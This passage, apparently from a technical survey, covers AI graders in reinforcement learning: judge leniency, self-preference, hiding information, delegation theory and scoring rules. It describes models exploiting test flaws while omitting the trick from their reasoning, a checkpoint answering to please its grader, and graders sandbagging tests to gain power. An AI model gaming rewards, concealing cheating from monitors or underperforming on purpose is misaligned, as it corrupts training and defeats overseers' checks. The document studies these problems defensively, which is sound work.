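| Low scorers retrained | −3.2 points | −1.1 points |
| Low scorers removed | −2.0 points | −0.7 points |
| High scorers deployed | −2.8 points | +0.4 points |

On HarmBench, 30 of 36 comparisons shifted towards leniency and three towards strictness. On WildGuard, 16 shifted towards leniency and 13 towards strictness. The summary averages that Gupta and colleagues give, from −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and message, are therefore too large in magnitude for the two sets combined.

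The largest shift in the 72 comparisons came from the deployment message, under which DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of the subtly harmful HarmBench outputs, down from 33.1% under the neutral prompt. All three judges became more lenient on average when the HarmBench prompt mentioned deployment, whereas concern for users would have made them stricter. But two of the three became stricter on WildGuard, so the leniency may be specific to one set of prompts. Mentioning permanent removal also had less effect than mentioning retraining, although removal is worse for the graded model. Neither result suggests that the judges were weighing outcomes to protect the graded model.

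The judges may have become more lenient because the messages mentioned an evaluation, rather than because of the stated consequences. Each message described the judge as taking part in a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision, while the neutral prompt didn't mention an evaluation. An extra prompt that mentioned an audit without any consequences would have separated the two effects. All three messages were also compared with the same set of neutral verdicts, so if a judge happened to flag too many outputs in that run, all three would appear to cause leniency.

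Some of the leniency was an improvement, since Qwen flagged 10% of the clearly safe HarmBench outputs under the neutral prompt but 7.3% under each of the messages. The shift was largest for subtly harmful outputs, where it averaged 5.9 points on HarmBench, compared with 2.2 for overtly harmful ones. In training, this unevenness matters more than the average shift, because uniform leniency cancels out.

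The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. However, the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear occasionally in any discussion of harmful text, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

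A developer can act on the result without settling these questions. The prompt can leave out what will happen to the graded model, because that has no bearing on the quality of its output. The judge may still need to know the output's intended use, such as that a medical explanation is for children. Even when the prompt leaves out the consequences, a judge can guess that a request to rate safety from 1 to 5 is part of some audit or training run, but that guess should be much the same for every output in a group.

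### Who wrote the output

A judge may favour text that it or a related model wrote. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 student answers in introductory programming. Three researchers and a language model scored the feedback on five criteria, such as whether it identified a flaw without giving away the answer. The model rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did.

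The researchers also rated the model's feedback above the teaching assistants' on average, so a preference for it was partly deserved. A generally lenient judge would overrate everyone's work, so a judge shows self-preference only if it overrates its own outputs by more than it overrates other people's. In an earlier study by Koutcheme and co-workers, which Chen and colleagues review, GPT-4 rated programming feedback written by GPT-3.5 more favourably than human experts did, which could reflect either favouritism towards a related model or general leniency.

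Removing names stops a judge from responding to the name, but not from responding to the style. A developer can measure the two separately by presenting the same outputs under different names. Suppose human experts consider a judge's own outputs and a rival's equally good, and the judge gives these average scores:

| Actual author | Presented under the judge's name | Presented under the rival's name |
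|---|---|---|
| Judge's own model | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Rival model | 6.9 | 6.5 |

When outputs are labeled with accurate names, the judge's own outputs lead by 1.1 points. The name accounts for 0.4 points of this lead and the text for 0.7, so hiding the names would leave most of it.

It isn't clear how easily style reveals an author. In another study that Chen and colleagues describe, 13 of the 22 students who guessed whether a person or a model had written their feedback guessed correctly, which is close to chance. But a judge could like a familiar style without identifying its author. Kim and Choi's results with unrelated graders suggest that changing the grader's model family removes more of this bias than deleting names does.

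The author model's name matters least in group-relative training, because the same model writes every output in a group. A bonus for familiar style, however, varies from output to output and trains the graded model to write more like the grader. Names matter more when a developer compares several models, or when the pass mark is fixed and a bonus for the name lifts some outputs over it.

### The graded model's reasoning

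Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Showing this reasoning to the grader would help it distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess, and might reveal cheating. But the reasoning is also useful to the people who oversee the training, and only if the model has no reason to make it look good.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Two solve it properly, two fail, and four pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Two of those four describe the trick in their reasoning. If the grader sees only the results, six attempts pass, and each gets a weight of +0.25 in a group-relative update. If the grader also reads the reasoning and fails the two attempts that describe the trick, four pass. The two silent exploits now get +0.5 each, and the two that revealed the flaw get −0.5. Training therefore favours cheating without mentioning it, and the developer loses the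 evidence that the tests need fixing.

Models do write down thoughts that a developer would want to read. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI training checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. Stray metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

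This behaviour became stronger with training. The researchers used an OpenAI test in which the grader's supposed preference conflicts with someone else's. They ran it on several checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, while responses to conflicts between other authorities changed little. In two honesty tests, whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task also affected the late checkpoint's behaviour much more than the early one's.

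A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the grader never sees it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that what it writes often does not match what it does. Hiding the reasoning removes only the direct reward for reasoning that looks good. The training update still changes the probability of whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer.

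The developer can still use the reasoning by giving it to a separate monitor whose reports go to people instead of into the reward. If the monitor finds a trick, the developer can fix the tests and regrade all the attempts, including those whose reasoning doesn't mention the trick. In the example, this would remove the reward from all four exploits. When the task is to show the working, as in a mathematical proof, the working is part of the output and the grader has to see it.

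### The task and its sources

Hiding the material that an output must conform to does much more damage. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judge different amounts of information and had a model revise its outputs using the judge's complaints. A program or an answer-based check then scored the revisions, so the judge never assessed its own advice.

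The main test used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The blind judge saw only the output, while the informed judge also saw the instruction. A second test used HaluEval QA, a set of questions with supporting source material, and the blind judge saw the question and answer but not the source. A third used arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and the blind judge saw the solution but not the problem. In a control condition, the model received no complaints, only an instruction to revise. In another, it received an error report from the checking program.

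| After one revision | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Instruction to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the model did far better revising without feedback than following the blind judge. It fixed about as many requirements either way (90 with the judge's complaints and 98 without), but it broke 331 with them and only 56 without. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the output already met. The other 146 were side effects of changes made for other reasons.

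The damage grew over three rounds on a subset of 300 outputs, with the share of requirements met falling from 85.1% to 73.1%, 70.6% and then 68.3%. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third, to about 92.6%. The model that received only an instruction to revise ended at 89.9%. The informed judge's small lead depended on pooling three verdicts, since a version with one verdict per output ended at 87.4%.

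Withholding the entire instruction is an extreme test, so Kumar and colleagues also showed the judge the user's request with only the checkable requirements removed. This resembles a judge that sees the user's request but not the developer's separate rules. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points after one round. It rose by 4.2 points when the judge saw a random 63% of the requirements, and by 4.8 points when the judge saw them all.

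The blind judge also did harm when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether the informed judge helped depended more on the model. With Gemini, the GSM8K score fell by 2 points even though the judge saw the problem, while with Haiku it rose by 5.7.

A more capable judge did not make up for missing sources. In a separate test, three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. The best judge reached a balanced accuracy of only 58.7% without the documents, while the worst reached 77.5% with them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of bad and good claims that a judge classifies correctly, and guessing gives 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

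These experiments involve revision, not training. Training would use a blind judge's scores instead of its advice, so the model wouldn't break a requirement by following a mistaken complaint. But mistaken complaints would still lower the scores of good outputs, and the judge wouldn't penalize flaws it couldn't see.

The judge can check claims against excerpts instead of full documents. On questions with retrieved passages, it found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source. The excerpts also led to slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36.

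Adding a reference summary made the judge worse at checking news summaries. When Kumar and colleagues gave it the original article to check against, it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When they added a good summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%. The judge seems to have treated facts from the article as unsupported if the reference summary left them out. But on HaluEval questions, which have a single correct answer, adding the reference answer to the source material raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points.

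Even seeing the question could mislead the judge. On HaluEval, a judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it did not. The researchers suggest that the judge used the question to form its own answer, then rejected answers that differed from it. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Deciding what to hide

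For each piece of information, a developer can ask whether it helps the grader predict quality, whether it helps the grader pursue a bias, and whether the grader could infer it anyway. If the grader can infer it perfectly, hiding it achieves nothing. If the grader can only guess, as when it guesses who wrote a text from the style, hiding the information makes the grader less precise both at predicting quality and at pursuing a bias.

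| Information | Predicts quality? | Serves a bias? | Can the grader infer it? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for the graded model | No | Yes | In outline | Hide |
| Author's name | Only when comparing models | Yes | Perhaps from style | Hide, and use an unrelated grader |
| Excuses for failure | If true | Yes | Rarely | Hide, and check separately |
| Private reasoning | Yes | It can, and grading it makes it less candid | Partly, from the answer | Hide, and monitor separately |
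| Requirements and sources | Yes | Rarely | No | Show the relevant parts |
| Reference answer | If few answers are acceptable | Rarely | On easy tasks | Show for single-answer tasks |

When a fact helps a grader judge quality but also increases its bias, whether to hide the fact depends on how many scores the developer will combine. Suppose that knowing the fact reduces the standard deviation of the grader's random error from 2 points to 1.5 but increases its bias from 0.2 points to 1. For a single score, the expected squared error is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 with the fact and 0.2² + 2² = 4.04 without it, so the grader should have the fact. Averaging four independent scores divides the random part by four and leaves the bias unchanged. The expected squared error is then 1.56 with the fact and 1.04 without it, so hiding the fact is better. Training combines thousands of scores, which strengthens the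 case for hiding it.

This calculation assumes that the grader's ignorance causes only random errors. If a grader never sees the sources, an invented fact that sounds plausible always passes, and more samples don't help. Training would then teach the graded model to invent such facts. Before hiding anything that predicts quality, the developer has to ask whether the graded model could learn to exploit what the grader doesn't know. It could easily exploit ignorance of the sources, but not ignorance of who wrote the output or what will happen to the model.

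## How much power over the reward a biased grader should have

After deciding what the grader sees, a developer has to decide how the grader's score affects the reward. It can treat the score as a report and let a person or a correction rule set the reward, or it can use the score directly in the training update, so that the grader sets the reward. Economists call the second option delegation, and much of their work on it follows Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. In the usual model, a person in charge lists the decisions they will accept and lets a better-informed but biased party choose among them.

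### Reports against discretion

In the cheap-talk example, a grader with full discretion over an output of quality θ takes the action θ + b, so the developer's loss is b². At a bias of 1/20, that loss was less than a sixth of the loss from asking the grader for a report. The table extends the comparison to larger biases.

| Bias b | Ask for a report | Full discretion | Discretion below a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
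| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

In this example, giving the grader full discretion beats asking for a report whenever the report carries any information. The loss is b² under full discretion and 1/48 + b² under a report with two bands, and the coefficient on b² is larger with more bands. Reports become uninformative at a bias of 0.25, but discretion still beats ignoring the grader until the bias reaches 0.289, where b² equals 1/12, the loss from ignoring the grader. Dessein (2002) shows that the person in charge prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty.

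In the last column, the grader can choose actions only up to 1 − b. With a bias of 0.2 the cap is 0.8, and the grader would choose a higher action whenever quality is above 0.6. Those outputs have an average quality of 0.8, so the cap gives them the same credit the developer would if it knew only that their quality was above 0.6. The loss is b² − (4/3)b³ for biases up to 0.5. At a bias of 0.5 the cap always binds, so the grader no longer affects the action.

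Delegating the decision to the grader loses its advantage over taking the grader's advice when the only choice is pass or fail. Suppose the developer wants to pass outputs worth at least 0.5, and the grader wants to pass those worth at least 0.45. If the grader recommends a pass for everything above 0.45, the recommended outputs are worth 0.725 on average and the rest 0.225, so the developer follows the advice and the outcome is the same as if the grader had decided.

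Delegation also requires the developer not to override the grader's decisions. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A developer that overrides every score that looks inflated is discounting the scores again. Discounting fails against a grader that adapts, but it does no harm with a frozen reward model.

### Three amounts of control over another model

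Dessein also identifies cases in which it is best to hand control to an intermediary. An AI grader is often such an intermediary, because the graded model may understand its own work better than the grader does. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this kind of chain. The graded model observes θ, and its ideal action is θ + b. The grader's ideal action is θ + w. The grader doesn't observe θ but learns b before the work begins, perhaps by reading the model's written reasoning. The developer's ideal action is θ. The developer knows w but not b, and decides how much control the grader gets over the graded model.

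The weakest form of control is approval, where the grader either lets the model act freely or imposes the fixed action 1/2, the best choice for a developer with no information. The grader approves if (b − w)² is at most 1/12 + w². The developer loses b² if the grader approves and 1/12 if it rejects.

A grader with more control can choose which actions the model may take. It sets a cap of 1 + 2w − b if the model's bias is higher than its own, and a floor of 2w − b if the model's bias is lower. Write d for the difference b − w. As long as d is between −1/2 and 1/2, the developer's loss is

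d² − (4/3)|d|³ + 2wd(1 − 2|d|) + w².

For larger differences, the grader imposes its own favourite fixed action, w + 1/2, and the developer loses 1/12 + w².

A grader with the most control can attach any reward to each action. It chooses the reward −2(b − w)a, which shifts the model's preferred action from θ + b to θ + w. This is the grader's own preferred action, and the developer loses w² whatever the model's bias b was.

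Suppose the grader's bias is 0.1, and the graded model has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise. Under approval, the grader lets both kinds of model act freely, so the developer loses 0.09 with the biased model and nothing with the unbiased one. (It would have preferred the fixed action for the biased model, since 1/12 is about 0.083, but this grader approves any bias up to about 0.41.)

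With permission sets, the grader caps the biased model at 0.9, where the developer would have chosen 0.7, and the developer loses 0.0633. The grader also forbids the unbiased model any action below 0.2, because its objective favors more credit for poor work, and the developer loses 0.0027. With free choice of reward, the grader reduces the biased model's bias from 0.3 to 0.1 but gives the unbiased model a bias of 0.1. The developer loses 0.01 in each case.

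| Chance that the graded model is biased | Approval | Permission sets | Free choice of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

Approval is best for the developer when p is below about 0.091, permission sets are best from there up to about 0.121, and free choice of reward is best above that. The order reverses as the grader's own bias, w, grows. If p stays at 5%, free choice is best when w is below about 0.058, permission sets are best from there up to about 0.083, and approval is best above that.

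No developer will know p or w precisely enough to use these cut-offs, and the regimes perform almost equally well near them, so the reason for the pattern is more useful. A grader that can choose any reward replaces the model's bias with its own, which helps if the model's bias is usually larger. A grader that can only approve or reject leaves a good model's behavior unchanged. In this theory, more control never hurts the grader, so its argument for more control would not be evidence that more control helps the developer.

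Bergemann and colleagues compare each regime to existing practice. Approval resembles set-ups where a trusted monitor either releases an untrusted model's output or falls back on a safer system. Permission sets resemble software that restricts which tools an agent may call. For free choice of reward, they cite a training design by Kenton and co-workers, in which a second model criticises an output before a judge sets the reward. This design reduced reward hacking, but it is only a loose match because the critic influences the reward without choosing it.

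A developer that knows w could also add its own term, −2wa, to whatever reward the grader chooses. The two terms sum to −2ba, and the graded model chooses θ. This works if the grader ignores the extra term. A grader that anticipates it will choose a reward that offsets it, as the adaptive grader in the cheap-talk model offsets a discount.

### A reward menu that makes honesty optimal

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a reward menu that removes even an adaptive grader's reason to misreport, without the developer having to know w. The grader reports the graded model's bias as b̂, and each possible report selects one reward schedule. Every schedule allows the ordinary actions from 0 to 1 and two extreme ones, ā and 1 − ā, which lie the same distance outside that range. It forbids everything else. The rewards are:

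- −2b̂a for an ordinary action a;
- (ā − 1)² − 2āb̂ for the high extreme, ā;
- (ā − 1)² − 2(1 − ā)b̂ for the low extreme, 1 − ā.

The linear term cancels a bias of b̂, so the graded model acts as if its bias were b − b̂. If the report is honest, this difference is zero and the model chooses θ.

Without the extremes, a grader with a bias of 0.1 would understate the model's bias by 0.1 and get the action θ + 0.1. The extremes prevent this because of how the menu prices them. By choosing ā instead of the top ordinary action, 1, the graded model gains

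2(ā − 1)(θ + b − b̂ − 1).

After an honest report, this is never positive, because θ is at most 1. If the grader has understated the bias, this is positive for the best outputs, and the graded model jumps to ā. If the grader has overstated the bias, the model jumps to the low extreme for the worst outputs. These jumps punish the grader for lying, even if nobody detects the lie.

The extremes must be far enough away to outweigh anything the grader could gain. If the grader's bias is at most w̄ in either direction, the upper extreme, ā, must exceed 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄). For a bound of 0.1 this is about 1.56, so a developer could set the extremes at 1.6 and −0.6.

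| Grader's report | What the graded model does | Grader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (honest) | θ | 0.0100 |
| 0.29 | θ + 0.01, but 1.6 for the top 1% of outputs | 0.0106 |
| 0.20 | θ + 0.1, but 1.6 for the top 10% of outputs | 0.0303 |

Reporting 0.20 gives the grader its ideal action for 90% of outputs but still triples its loss. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is better for the grader than any lie, however small, for any bias within the bound and any bias of the graded model that the menu covers. The developer then gets θ with certainty and loses nothing.

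### Conditions the menu depends on

The proof assumes that the grader knows the graded model's bias exactly. An honest mistake triggers the menu's extremes just as a lie does. With the extremes at 1.6 and −0.6, an honest report that is off by 0.05 in either direction gives the developer a loss of 0.022. If the grader could choose the reward freely and made the same errors, the average loss would be 0.0125, of which 0.01 comes from the grader's bias. In this example, the menu is worse than free choice once honest errors exceed about 0.027, or roughly a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

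It is hard to see how a grader could be that accurate. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the grader might infer the bias from the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can be incomplete, and using it to set the reward would make it less candid.

The developer also needs a correct bound on the grader's bias. Suppose the developer sets the extremes for a bound of 0.1, but the grader's bias is 0.3. The grader then does best by understating the model's bias by about 0.17, which lowers the grader's loss from 0.09 to 0.04. The developer loses 0.107, more than it would by ignoring both models and imposing 1/2. A cautious developer can choose a looser bound, but a bound of 0.25 requires an extreme action above 2, and a bound of 1 requires one above 3.7.

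The menu also assumes that the grader's objective depends on what the graded model ends up doing. The extreme actions deter misreporting only if poor or absurdly excessive actions are bad by the grader's own objective. They don't deter a frozen reward model that favors certain words, or a judge that scores each text without regard to what follows. If such a grader consistently misjudges the model's bias, the menu turns the error into extreme actions, whereas a simple correction would have removed it. A grader whose objective is to get as much credit as possible for every output would misreport to obtain ā. The menu suits a grader that pursues a goal across cases and has a moderate bias, and there is little evidence that any current grader fits this description.

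The developer must also be able to carry out the threat. In the model, an action is a number and the loss is the square of its distance from θ, so an action of 1.6 is bad but tolerable. For an AI agent with access to real systems, an action far outside the sensible range might destroy data or spend money, and a developer would be reckless to leave it available and reward it. Extreme actions could be harmless in a simulated environment, but then the threat works only if the grader's objective also covers simulated actions.

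A model in training also has to learn which actions are rewarded by trying them, including extreme actions that an honest report makes only slightly less attractive than ordinary ones. For an output worth 0.95, the high extreme falls short of the top ordinary action by 0.06. Noisy rewards or incomplete learning could therefore produce extreme actions even when the grader reports honestly. The theory leaves this out because it is static and assumes that the graded model always finds its best action. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to relationships in which today's reports and actions affect tomorrow's permissions.

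### Fixed prizes for graders of unknown leniency

Some graders may have no favourites but dislike giving low marks. *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020) studies such a reviewer, who observes how hard several workers tried. The reviewer cares about the employer's profit plus k times the workers' total well-being, and only the reviewer knows k. The model doesn't allow the employer to tie the reviewer's pay to the verdict, because that would mean paying more for harsh reviews.

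An employer who knows how lenient a reviewer is can allow for it. In one of their examples, two workers each receive 0.16 if both try hard, and a worker values pay at its square root. If one shirks, he gets nothing and the employer pays the other 1.15. A reviewer whose leniency, k, is 3 dislikes punishing the shirker, but the large payment to the other worker makes up for it, so the reviewer is indifferent between the two reports and can tell the truth. The 1.15 payment works only when k is 3. A slightly more or less lenient reviewer prefers one of the reports regardless of what the workers did.

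When k is unknown, the employer's total payment cannot depend on the reported efforts. If it did, a reviewer who cares enough about the workers would choose reports that raise it, and one who cares enough about the employer would choose reports that lower it. Letina and colleagues prove that the employer can then do no better than a contest, in which she fixes a set of prizes in advance and the reviewer decides only who gets which. The reviewer cannot inflate everybody's rating because there are no additional prizes to hand out. Since every allocation gives the workers the same total well-being, a reviewer who cares about all of them equally gains nothing by misreporting.

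If the workers are risk-averse, the best set of prizes gives everyone the same amount except one worker, who gets nothing. One empty prize is enough to punish a shirker, and it exposes the others to as little risk as possible. But even when everyone has worked hard, one worker chosen at random gets nothing, and the employer has to compensate the workers for that risk. With two workers and square-root utility, her profit is 79% of what it would be if she could observe and control effort. The loss shrinks as the number of workers grows, and it vanishes if the workers don't mind risk.

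This result supports the forced rankings that General Electric used, which penalised some employees even in excellent teams. Lang's contract supports the opposite conclusion, because in it bunched high ratings are efficient and a forced ranking would disturb them. The conclusions differ because Lang's employer does not favour the workers, whereas a lenient reviewer who is allowed to reward everyone may do so regardless of performance.

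Group-relative weights also have a fixed total (zero), but unlike prizes, the individual weights can vary. For example, four outputs might deserve scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2.

| Output | Accurate score | Weight | Weight if every score rises by 1 | If only D's rises by 4 | If only D's rises by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
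| D | 2 | −4 | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Leniency cancels out if it raises all four scores equally. But a grader that avoids giving 2s can raise D, the worst output, to a 6, which removes most of its penalty. A grader biased towards D can make it the most strongly reinforced of the four outputs.

A developer could impose true fixed prizes by asking the grader only which output is worst, then giving that output a weight of −3 and the others +1 each. A grader that is lenient but has no favourite can no longer spare D without naming another output as worst, which it has no reason to prefer. A grader that favours D will name C instead, so fixed prizes limit the effect of favouritism but don't eliminate it. Letina and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest blind review, which helps if the favouritism depends on a name but does little if it depends on writing style.

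Fixed prizes can also make a slight bias much worse. Suppose all four outputs are equally good, three of them flatter the user, and the grader adds a tenth of a point for flattery. In ordinary group-relative scoring without rescaling, the plain output gets a weight of −0.075. If the grader has to name a loser, the plain output gets −3, forty times as much, and this happens in every such group. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect, giving it −1.7.) An unbiased grader would pick the loser at random, which adds noise but doesn't systematically favour one kind of output. Viswanathan and colleagues' finding that a forced split at the median did worse than raw scores is another reason for caution. Quotas are a remedy for general leniency, but a developer should avoid them when the outputs are often equally good and the grader may favour a particular kind of content.

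### Limiting how many outputs the grader can affect

A more pessimistic developer may suspect the grader is an opponent. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, where 40% of cases need treatment, the AI's advice is worth using only if the designer is more than 60% confident that the AI is aligned. They also show that the designer can do better by limiting how many cases the AI can affect.

The AI receives an attribute that divides cases into groups and reports how common the need for treatment is in each group, but it never decides individual cases. If the attribute singles out slightly under 20% of cases, the AI can get at most that group treated. To get the other 80% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need it. That would mean more than 40% of all cases need treatment, which contradicts the known base rate. An aligned AI can therefore improve the designer's payoff by up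 to 0.2 per case, and an opposed one can reduce it by at most 0.2. With the original attribute, which splits the cases 40% to 60%, the best outcome is 0.4 and the worst is −0.6.

| Confidence that the AI is aligned | Ignore the AI | Attribute singles out 20% | Attribute singles out 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| 55% | 0 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 0 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

The restricted attribute is best when confidence is between one-half and two-thirds. A developer could apply the same idea to a grader by basing rewards on ordinary tests and letting the grader change the decision only for a small group of outputs.

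When the base rate is below one third, there is no such intermediate range. If 30% of outputs are good and the grader can affect a share q of all outputs, with q at most 30%, the result lies between −q and +q. A developer that cares only about the average result should set q to 30% if it is more than 50% confident in the grader, and to zero otherwise. But a developer that will tolerate wrong acceptances for at most 10% of outputs can set q to 10% and be sure of staying within that limit.

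A developer that uses one grader for several kinds of task should not restrict it equally on all of them. Suppose 65% of outputs are good on one task and 52% on another, so the developer accepts everything by default. On the first task, limiting the grader to a group of 30% of outputs lowers the best case by 0.05 and raises the worst case by 0.35. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance that the grader's objective is opposed to the developer's exceeds 12.5%. On the second task, the corresponding group is only 4% of outputs, which makes the grader nearly useless, and the restriction is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 48%.

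Fudenberg and Liang's figures combine the best or worst AI with the most or least favourable facts, so the figures for a real grader should fall between these extremes. The figures also depend on an accurate base rate, which training keeps changing. Limiting the grader's share of outputs does not limit its cumulative effect on the graded model if it misuses that share in the same direction in every batch.

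Bergemann and colleagues find that when more capable systems are less biased, a developer can test a grader first and give it more power if it does well. A weak and biased grader cannot fake the ability needed to earn more power, and the developer does as well as if it had known each system's ability and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, a capable grader can deliberately underperform in the test and receive the freedom meant for a less biased one. Testing then achieves nothing, and the developer should offer every grader the same set of permitted actions.

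A developer can also reduce the grader's share of every reward, rather than the number of outputs it affects. If the reward is λ times the grader's score plus 1 − λ times a test result, a one-point bias counts as λ points. With β at 0.5, a one-point bias multiplies a favoured output's odds by 7.4 if the grader sets the whole reward, but by 1.6 if it sets only a quarter. But when every output in a group gets the same test result, the grader alone determines the differences between their rewards. If the update then divides by the group's standard deviation, λ cancels out, and the grader has as much influence over that group as if there had been no tests.

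## Rewarding graders for accurate reports

Besides limiting a biased grader's power, a developer can reward the grader for being accurate. The reward menu did this indirectly, through what the graded model went on to do. To measure accuracy, the developer can compare a report with a known outcome, other graders' reports, or the result of an audit. The developer can then use the resulting score as the reward in training the grader, or to choose between graders. A frozen grader doesn't respond to rewards, so its score is only a measurement.

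### Known outcomes

Suppose a grader reports a probability that a program will pass a hidden set of tests, and the developer then runs the tests. A scoring rule computes a reward from the reported probability and the result. The rule is proper if the grader maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual estimate, and strictly proper if any other report gives it a lower expected reward.

The most obvious rule subtracts the distance between the grader's report and the result from the grader's score, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. This rule is not proper, because a grader that believes the program has a 70% chance of passing does best by reporting 100%. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, subtracts the squared distance instead, so the same grader does best by reporting 70%.

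| Report | Expected loss, distance | Expected loss, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the quadratic score, a grader that believes the probability is p and reports r expects to lose (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from uncertainty about the result, which the report cannot change. The first term comes from misreporting and is very small for small lies. Exaggerating by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the expected loss, while exaggerating by 0.3 adds 0.09. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the grader gave to the actual result. It is also strictly proper, and it puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

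### Reports that also decide what passes

A proper score ensures honesty only if the grader gains nothing else from its report. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study reports that earn a score for accuracy and also trigger a decision. Their main example is an AI agent that asks for permission to act and reports its chance of success. The same model fits a grader that wants outputs accepted and reports the probability that each one is good.

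The grader loses β(r − p)² for reporting a probability r that an output is good when the actual probability is p, and it gains γ if the developer accepts the output. In the paper's running example, γ/β is 0.09 and the developer breaks even on an output with a 40% chance of being good. If the developer accepts every report of at least 0.4, the grader can get an output accepted that has only a 10% chance of being good, because the penalty for exaggerating by 0.3 equals the gain from acceptance.

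A developer who expects this exaggeration can raise the acceptance threshold to 0.7. Exaggerating is then barely worthwhile for the grader when an output's probability is 0.4, and not worthwhile when it is lower. The grader reports probabilities below 0.4 and above 0.7 honestly, and reports 0.7 for everything in between. The developer accepts exactly the outputs it wants, although many of the reports are false.

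Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve and prove that one exists for every strictly proper score, provided that the grader doesn't value acceptance too much. In the example, γ/β can be at most 0.36, which is the score a grader expects to lose by raising its report from 0.4 to 1. To set the reserve, the developer would have to estimate how much the grader values acceptance, but they wouldn't have to move it when training changes how common good outputs are. The table assumes that outputs' chances of being good are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the developer gains an output's chance of being good minus 0.4 by accepting it.

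| Actual γ/β | Average gain, bar at 0.4 | Average gain, bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no interest in acceptance) | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| 0.16 | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| 0.36 | 0.100 | 0.135 |

A moderate error in the estimate does little harm, because the outputs it causes the developer to misjudge are close to break-even. But if the grader has no interest in acceptance, a bar of 0.7 reduces the gain by a quarter.

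No acceptance rule can both sort outputs perfectly and keep the grader's reports honest. The distortion in the reports is easy to undo when the chance of acceptance rises linearly with the report. For example, if an output reported at 0.6 has a 60% chance of acceptance, the grader adds 0.045 to every report unless that would exceed the maximum, and the developer can subtract it. But this rule accepts many bad outputs and rejects many good ones, and the average gain is only about 0.137.

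The developer could replace the sharp cut-off with a chance of acceptance that rises in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7, and would still accept the same outputs. If the slope is gentler but still reaches 1 at 0.7, the grader's reports for some outputs just above break-even will be too low to make acceptance certain. The resulting loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so a slope that is slightly too gentle does almost no harm.

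Lovén and Tarkoma discuss several ways to restore honesty or limit the damage. The only complete solution is to stop the report from affecting the decision, but then the developer can't use it to choose outputs. An outside verifier could block false reports, but a developer with such a verifier would hardly need the grader. Comparing many graders' reports could expose an unnatural cluster at exactly 0.7, though a shift common to all of them would look like a real change in quality. A developer can also penalize false reports more heavily. Quadrupling β halves the largest exaggeration, from 0.3 to 0.15.

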